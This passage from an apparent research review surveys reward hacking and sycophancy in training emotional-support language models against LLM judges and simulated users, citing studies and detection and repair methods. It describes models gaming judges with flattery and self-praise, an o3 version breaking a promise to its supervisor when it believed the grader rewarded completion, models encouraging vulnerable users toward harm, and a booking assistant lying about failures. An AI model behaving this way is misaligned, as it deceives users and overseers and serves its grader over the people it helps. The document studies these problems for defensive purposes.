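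The judge had passed a reasonable check before training. Gandhi and colleagues tested four candidate criteria and kept the two on which the ratings of a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation above 0.5 with human ratings. The small model they used as the judge also had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude on both criteria, but this agreement did not last through training.

All the exploits worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use as the training judge. This suggests that a stronger judge would have resisted them, but the policy learned these exploits by training against a weaker judge. A policy trained against Claude might have found different ones.

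Some of these habits would be especially hard to detect in emotional support. Restating what the employee said about her colleague can show that the policy understood her, and a question can invite her to say more. Both count as empathy under the peer-support definition. A judge would have to notice that the restatement added nothing or that she had already answered the question.

### How a judge's preference becomes an exploit

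Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is difficult to say which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the reply has the favoured feature.

The feature was a set of words, a tone of blessing, praise of the reply's own quality, or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and health questions in eight runs, each with one added bias. Six of the runs led to reward hacking. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor replies during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor replies.

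| Favoured feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of blessing | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy learned to exploit features sooner when they tended to appear in good replies. The researchers suggest that training on the real task makes such features more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. The two biases that the policy never exploited probably favoured features too rare in those tasks for it to discover.

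A policy trained for emotional support is therefore likely to exploit warmth and praise early, because good supportive replies often contain them. Six runs with artificial biases can't establish this for a real empathy judge, but they suggest that a short training run without obvious hacking is weak evidence that hacking won't appear later. In the health task, self-praise did not take hold until step 460. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 at the end, whereas training without the added bias raised it to 47.4.

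### What RLVER's length check can rule out

Wang and colleagues tracked output length on 30 test cases during training to check whether RLVER's models had raised their emotion scores by writing more. The PPO model with thinking at first wrote less than the PPO model without it, and its output grew longer only after its scores were already higher. The GRPO model with thinking wrote less than the GRPO model without it for most of training. They conclude that the models learned empathy "strategically, not via verbose reward hacking".

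The check is useful because length is the most common exploit, and the one that ruined Echo-N1's runs with a scalar reward model. It makes longer replies alone an unlikely explanation for how the thinking models took the lead in score. It is less informative about later gains, when scores and length could rise together. A direct test would be to shorten the final model's replies without changing their content and have the simulated user score them again.

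Measuring response length can't rule out flattery, because flattery takes few words. Telling the employee that she was incredibly brave adds about as many tokens as telling her that the deadline is Friday. RLVER's own analysis shows that praise became much more frequent as the emotion score rose. Some of that praise was probably deserved and welcome, but the only evidence that it helped is the simulated user's higher score, which would also rise if the simulated user overrated praise.

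The increase in "deep empathy" is ambiguous for the same reason. Two of the category's four strategies are forms of self-disclosure: agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about the supporter's own life. Agreement may be flattery, and a language model has to make up any story about its own life. Counting the four strategies separately would show how much of the increase came from understanding the user.

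### When a model learns what its grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without having any beliefs about it, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, in which a model has beliefs about its grader and acts on them. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high grade behaves identically to one that aims to help whenever the grader rewards helping.

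Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model gave more weight to its grader's preferences or its users' by changing its beliefs about both. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents that described the grader as preferring one coding style and users as preferring the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. If both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, the model gave more weight to the grader than to the users.

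They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

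In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues caution that reward-seeking can depend on the setting. Nobody has run the test on a model trained with an emotion reward. The results would be harder to interpret for RLVER, where the simulated user is also the grader. The user's and grader's preferences differ only when a real person with different preferences replaces the simulated user. With an outside judge, as in Echo-N1, developers could run the test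 directly by having the documents describe the judge as favouring long expressions of sympathy and users as favouring short replies.

### Auditing before training

To measure exposure, Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 responses from each starting model, about 5 per cent of what one training run produces, and a test of the judge on each pattern. A developer of an emotional-support model could count hollow praise, invented experiences and needless questions in the starting model's replies, then have people decide how often the judge overrates them. But the audit covers only the patterns on the developer's list, and it does not predict whether a pattern will later take over.

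Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe a way to find more exploits. Instead of training the model, they have a second language model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to raise the reward. If the reward has a loophole, the highest-scoring instructions often describe it in plain language. One of their tests rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. A model trained by reinforcement learning learned this rule but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning, while the optimised instructions stated it explicitly.

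Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as this method, so developers could feasibly try the method before each training run. In most experiments, the second model had explicit instructions to look for loopholes, and all the exploits were simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning. A habit that builds up over a long conversation might be harder to discover or to describe in an instruction.

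### Stronger, separate and multiple judges

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger training judge considerably reduces exploitation, but it can't fix a poor rubric. Even when the model was trained with their strong judge, leading models that graded answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the criteria mostly rewarded including information. A rubric that gives credit for validation, a question and encouragement could similarly produce replies that contain all three without comforting the user.

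Developers can detect exploitation by keeping a separate judge out of training and watching for when its scores stop following the training judge's. This works only if the two judges have different weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the separate "gold" judge, but only because their outputs exploited its weaknesses too. One reached a win rate of 89.6 per cent on a creative-writing benchmark this way.

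Another option is to train with several judges at once. *Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed, combines several judges' scores into the reward and uses how much the judges disagree. Pattern A appears in 2 per cent of 256 responses. If three judges each accept it 60 per cent of the time, make independent errors and must all agree, its acceptance rate falls to 21.6 per cent and its expected rewards per step fall from 3.1 to 1.1. If all three make the same errors, neither figure falls. Shared errors are a concern because Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges, which came from the same company, made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions.

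### Repairing the judge during training

When developers notice an exploit, they can block it with a rule or retrain the judge to reject it. Lyu and colleagues simulated such a repair by automatically rejecting one pattern in each of four repeated runs, and the policy found something else to exploit in all four. In the two runs that blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, a different exploit appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar result with their filters. Repeated repair can also give a false sense of progress if the judge and policy come to share blind spots, which Wang, Tian and colleagues warn may happen when the two keep adapting to each other.

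Repairing an exploit depends on noticing it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late replies in the training records, without access to the judge's internal scores, and looks for habits that have spread. It located the start of hacking in all six of their affected runs, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained hacking, they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. For a dialogue model, the agent would also have to decide whether a rise in praise was an exploit or an improvement.

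### Stopping early

If true quality rises and then falls, developers can stop training near the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

The training reward can't show when to stop training, because it usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how probable those answers are for it with and without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the policy has learned to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. Within each run, this signal correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of their peak.

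RLVER has no rubric, but a developer could instead show the policy the simulated user's hidden intention and measure the gap in the same way. The developer could use this signal to tell when the policy had stopped getting better at serving that intention, but not whether the intention was a bad one to serve. Stopping training at the peak would also keep any flattery the policy had already learned.

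## How validation-seeking simulated users change the trained model

A policy can become sycophantic even when its grader makes no mistakes, because a simulated user who wants to hear that she did nothing wrong will reward the policy for saying so. Simulating such a user more accurately would reinforce sycophancy even more reliably, so developers also have to consider which users they train with.

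### Warmth, validation and endorsement

Warmth is a matter of tone. Validating a feeling means telling someone it makes sense, while endorsing their conduct means telling them they acted rightly or did nothing wrong. A reply can be warm and validating without endorsing what the person did. For example, the policy could tell the employee who shouted at her colleague: "I'm so sorry. Watching him take credit for a year of your work must have hurt, and anyone would be angry. Shouting at him in front of everyone still wasn't fair to the team, and I think an apology would help."

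A simulated user who wanted comfort might reward this reply. A validation-seeking user, whose hidden goal is to be praised or told that they did nothing wrong, would probably give it a lower score because of its last sentence. Wang and colleagues included both kinds of user among RLVER's 500 training profiles.

| Hidden goal | Profiles |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Sincere praise for specific actions | 57 |
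| Guidance towards self-reflection | 66 |
| Critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| Attentive listening | 63 |
| Analysis of other people's motives | 60 |
| Practical advice | 58 |

The top two rows add up to 123 validation-seeking users, or 24.6 per cent. Some of them may deserve validation, since a person can be blameless or have done something worth praising.

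### Endorsing some users or everyone

The policy has no access to the simulated user's hidden goal. It could learn targeting, which means recognising validation-seeking users from what they write and endorsing them, while staying candid with everyone else. Or it could learn to endorse everyone more readily.

In the invented example below, a validation-seeking user gives a reward of 0.9 after an endorsement and 0.5 after a candid reply. Every other user gives 0.6 after an endorsement and 0.7 after a candid reply. The table shows the average reward for each strategy.

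| Validation-seeking users | Candid with everyone | Endorse everyone | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 12% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 24.6% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Targeting earns the most reward whenever any users seek validation, but it requires the policy to tell users apart. A policy that can't do this earns more by endorsing everyone once more than 20 per cent of users seek validation. That threshold depends on the invented rewards, so only an experiment can show what happens with RLVER's users.

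### Changing the share of validation-seeking users

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang and colleagues trained RLVER's starting model with GRPO on RLVER's profiles. They varied only the share of validation-seeking users, which was 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 per cent. Qwen3.6, an open language model, played the users. They did one training run with the 12 per cent mix and three with each of the others.

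The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had found half of these posters at fault. Each policy replied once to each post, and two language models from different families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, judged the replies. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so the warm reply to the employee above would not count.

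The starting model endorsed 34 per cent of at-fault posters. The three policies trained without validation-seeking users endorsed 34 to 36 per cent, so training on the emotion score alone did not raise the endorsement rate. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised the rate by 3.1 points when measured with Qwen3.6 and 4.4 points with Gemma-4.

To check the judges, two people who did not know the hypothesis labelled 150 replies. On the 132 where the two agreed, the judges matched their labels at least 96 per cent of the time. The judges also seldom mistook warmth for endorsement. Of 52 warm replies that named a fault, they marked only 7 as endorsements. With a third, more lenient judge, the rise among posters who asked for honesty was only 1.1 points per 10, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

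Asking for honesty did not measurably limit the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. Across the six runs with 24.6 or 50 per cent validation-seeking users, endorsement rose by 12.7 points when posters made no request and by 11.1 when they asked to be told if they were wrong. The request reduced the rise by an estimated 13 per cent, with a margin of error from below zero to about a third. It had little effect even before training, lowering the untrained model's endorsement rate by less than 4 points.

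The effect also persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a judge's rating of the whole dialogue. This judge saw neither the user's profile nor the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to 50 per cent still increased endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The increase was 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion score. However, the judge could read the users' messages, whose tone follows the emotion score, and its ratings correlated with that score at 0.76. Hiding users' goals from the judge therefore doesn't solve the problem.

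### A lower bar, not worse judgement

The policy may have endorsed more at-fault posters because it had become worse at telling who was at fault, or because it had become readier to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory separates these explanations. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

discrimination = z(endorsement rate, not at fault) − z(endorsement rate, at fault)

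criterion = −[z(endorsement rate, not at fault) + z(endorsement rate, at fault)] ÷ 2.

Discrimination is zero if the policy endorses both groups equally often, and a lower criterion means it endorses posters more readily. The starting model endorsed 61% of the not-at-fault posters and 34% of the at-fault ones. The z values for these rates are 0.28 and −0.41, which give a discrimination of about 0.69 and a criterion of about 0.07.

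Based on Qwen3.6's labels, raising the share of validation-seeking users by 50 points lowered the criterion by 0.46 and raised discrimination by 0.12. Applying these changes to the starting values and converting back to endorsement rates gives about 0.79 and 0.50. The last row of the table is a hypothetical contrast in which only at-fault posters receive more endorsements.

| Case | Not at fault | At fault | Discrimination | Criterion |
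|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| After 50 more points of share | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Invented loss of discrimination | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.14 |

The policy therefore separated the two groups at least as well as before but endorsed both more often. With Gemma-4's labels, the criterion fell even more, by 0.69, and discrimination did not clearly change.

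With 500 posters in each group, the model would endorse about 250 at-fault posters, up from 170, and about 395 blameless ones, up from 305. Whether this is harmful overall depends on how much worse it is to endorse someone at fault than to withhold endorsement from someone blameless. For someone who has asked to be told if they were wrong, the undeserved endorsement is surely the worse mistake.

### Why the bar moved for everyone

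The policy had little information about what each user wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that predicting a user's goal from the opening message gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The policy also rarely produced a challenging reply, so GRPO seldom had one to compare with an endorsement. As a result, the endorsement rate rose from 71 to 92 per cent even among training users whose goal was reflection or analysis.

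Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when optimisation increases agreement. For the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, their result can be written as

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(reward ÷ β) for agreeing replies ÷ the same average for other replies).

When optimisation is weak, the model comes to agree more often if agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than other replies. But if the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, even a sizeable reward gap has little effect.

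The formula also suggests why discrimination survived. If β is 0.1 and endorsing a poster always earns 0.07 more than not endorsing them, the odds of endorsement double for every poster. The endorsement rate rises from 0.34 to 0.51 for at-fault posters and from 0.61 to 0.76 for blameless ones, which leaves discrimination at about 0.68. A uniform bonus for endorsement therefore produces nearly the pattern Zhang and colleagues measured. But the formula describes the end point of optimisation, and they stopped after 100 steps, so it can't predict the size of the change or whether endorsement would have kept rising.

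### When the policy can see who wants validation

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each user's goal stated, either in the policy's instructions or in the user's first message. These policies mostly learned to match their endorsements to the stated goal. Stating the goal did not make endorsements depend more on whether the poster was at fault. When the test conversation stated a validation-seeking goal, the policies endorsed at least 96 per cent of posters, whether at fault or not. When it stated another goal, their endorsement rate for at-fault posters was 5 to 31 points lower than the starting model's, according to Qwen3.6.

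Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already found a more alarming form of targeting. They trained a model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, partly in therapy-style conversations with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as misuse drugs. Some users gave good ratings for encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of all users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with the rest. This fits the invented example, in which targeting raises the total reward however few such users there are, because it doesn't reduce the reward from other users.

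Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can't tailor its replies to individual annotators in this way. But a chatbot that remembers previous conversations may have enough information to learn which users like to be endorsed, if developers train it on those users' reactions.

### Tests that missed the change

A developer could easily overlook the lower bar. Zhang and colleagues ran three existing benchmarks on their trained policies:

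- ELEPHANT's measure of validation did not rise, because it counts most warm replies as validating even if they name the poster's fault.
- SycophancyEval, which tests whether a model gives in to a user's wrong answer, mostly stayed within about 4 points of the starting model for the Qwen policies.
- Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, showed no relationship to the share of validation-seeking users.

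A high emotion score can also be misleading. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's models and untrained ones in 480 conversations with difficult simulated users, including some who pressed for unconditional validation. RLVER's PPO model with thinking reached an average final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size, but it was not measurably better at tracking the users' emotional states. The benchmark penalises formulaic replies, but a model could still satisfy a user who demands validation by giving it in a personal way. The study did not measure whether the models endorsed users who were at fault, so the higher score does not show that RLVER's model resisted the pressure.

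### Released models and a prediction that failed

Zhang and colleagues then tested models that other groups had released. They had predicted in writing that two of them, RLVER's GRPO model without thinking and the 4-billion-parameter MINT model, would be more likely than their starting models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The RLVER model's endorsement rate rose by 3.1 points with Qwen3.6 as the judge and 5.6 with Gemma-4. The MINT model's rate changed by −0.4 and +2.6 points, so the prediction that both would show the effect failed.

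Endorsement rose in five of the six usable models according to both judges. In Kardia-R1, it rose from 30 to 64 per cent. But Kardia-R1 and MINT learned from graded replies without any validation-seeking simulated users, so the user mix can't explain their results. The released models also differ from their starting points in several ways. The results show that the problem extends beyond one laboratory's experiment, but they don't establish a single cause.

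### How far the result carries

Reddit verdicts are a debatable standard of fault, because voters hear only the poster's side and judge it by their own norms. The central finding, that endorsement rose, would still hold if some verdicts were wrong, because every policy answered the same posts and endorsement rose both for posters Reddit blamed and for those it didn't. Wrong verdicts would mainly make the policies look worse than they are at telling who was at fault. They matter more to the claim that the extra endorsements did harm, because some posters whom Reddit blamed may have deserved support.

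The mix with 0 per cent validation-seeking users is not neutral. If Zhang and colleagues kept the other goals in the same proportions, about 35 per cent of the users in that mix wanted guided self-reflection or critical analysis, and they may have held endorsement down. If all the users had wanted only to be listened to, endorsement might have risen even without anyone seeking praise or agreement.

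The controlled experiments mostly used one small policy and one model as the simulated user. Three runs with the same mix of users could differ a lot. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 50 per cent validation-seeking users, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 18 to 22 points, but it also rose by 6 in one Llama run with none of these users. The effect transferred from Chinese training conversations to English test posts, which is impressive. But each test was a single reply to a written post, so it is not known how the policies would behave over a long conversation with someone in distress.

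### Other causes of sycophancy in training

Training for warmth can have a similar effect without simulated users. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The warm models were wrong more often on questions with known answers.

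| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer the user believed | 11 |

Two models fine-tuned on colder versions of the same conversations made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Both versions give a headline increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average increase for plain questions.

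These findings seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' 0 per cent runs, where training for empathy left endorsement unchanged, but the two experiments differ in important ways. Ibrahim and colleagues' models imitated a warm style everywhere and answered factual questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' policies could adopt any style that earned a reward, and some of their users wanted criticism. A developer can't assume that a carefully chosen mix of users will protect a model that first learned warmth by imitation.

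Ordinary preference data can also favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests or insists on something false, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. For 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies amplified the reward models' existing tendencies, increasing sycophancy on those questions and reducing it on the others.

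Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. RLVER is designed so that the simulated user who writes the messages also scores the replies. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from models or explicit rules could avoid human raters' biases, but simulated users can reintroduce the same bias if their profiles describe them as wanting agreement.

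The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update whose flattery Lambert describes. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also saw that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

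OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. This account is the company's own reconstruction, and several changes happened together, so it is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment. It does show that training on real users' approval can reward the wrong behaviour, and that a trial measuring approval can then fail to detect it.

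### Changing the users

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers audit and report the mix of simulated users as they would a reward function. This takes almost no effort and would let others judge how much endorsement the training rewarded. Developers could also remove the validation-seeking users. This remedy has the best experimental support of any, because endorsement did not rise in the Qwen runs without those users. But the starting model already endorsed a third of at-fault posters, and removing these users would not reduce that figure.

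The policy would also get less practice with people who want reassurance. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies. Others complained that the model never pushed back. One, who had health anxiety, said this fed their spiral of worry. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

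People who want affirmation don't necessarily benefit from it, and much of what they value may be warmth and validation of their feelings. A developer could therefore keep the validation-seeking simulated users but change how they react. Their mood could rise when a reply takes their feelings seriously and fall only when it points out a fault harshly. These users would be a less accurate simulation of people who insist on being told they were right, but they would no longer reward the policy for telling them so.

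Adding users who want candour could offset the incentive to endorse. Zhang and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. In the invented example, suppose 24.6 per cent of users are validation-seeking and another 24.6 per cent score the opposite way, giving 0.9 for candour and 0.5 for endorsement. The two groups cancel out, and the remaining users make candour the better strategy. However, RLVER already had 132 users who wanted reflection or critical analysis, and that was not enough. The added users would have to give endorsement clearly lower scores, and the policy would have to try candid replies often enough for GRPO to reinforce them. A short stage of imitating candid, kind replies might help with that.

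### Rewarding honesty separately

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such agreement from rising above its starting level. They prove that it changes the optimised policy no more than is needed to prevent that rise, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to evade detection by hinting at support without stating it.

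An advantage of simulated scenarios is that the developer can specify in the background who was at fault. A judge could then penalise replies that endorse a user who was at fault. It would also have to penalise replies that blame a user who wasn't, or the policy could earn the honesty reward by blaming every user. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalties of their own, with inconsistent results. One version removed all of the extra endorsement in one training run, part of it in another and none in a third.

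*Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats resistance to sycophancy, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity as separate goals. Each training example contains a good reply and several rejected ones, each failing on only one quality. For the employee, one rejected reply might be kind but tell her she was right to shout, while another might name her fault coldly. Training gives extra weight to any quality that falls too far behind. This directly teaches the model the difference between warmth and endorsement. However, the model learns from fixed examples, so the method would need adapting for live conversations with simulated users.

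General safety training is less promising. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into training, their model's harmful behaviour hardly decreased, even though its scores on safety benchmarks improved. They also had a judge remove bad conversations from the training data. This stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

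Developers who try any of these remedies should test at-fault and blameless users separately, with and without a request for honesty. Zhang and colleagues advise adjusting the criterion because discrimination is intact, but discrimination is poor, at 0.69. If a developer raised the criterion until the starting model endorsed only 10 per cent of at-fault posters, the model would endorse only 28 per cent of blameless ones. To improve results for both groups, the policy would have to judge more accurately who was at fault, and changing the user mix barely affected its accuracy.
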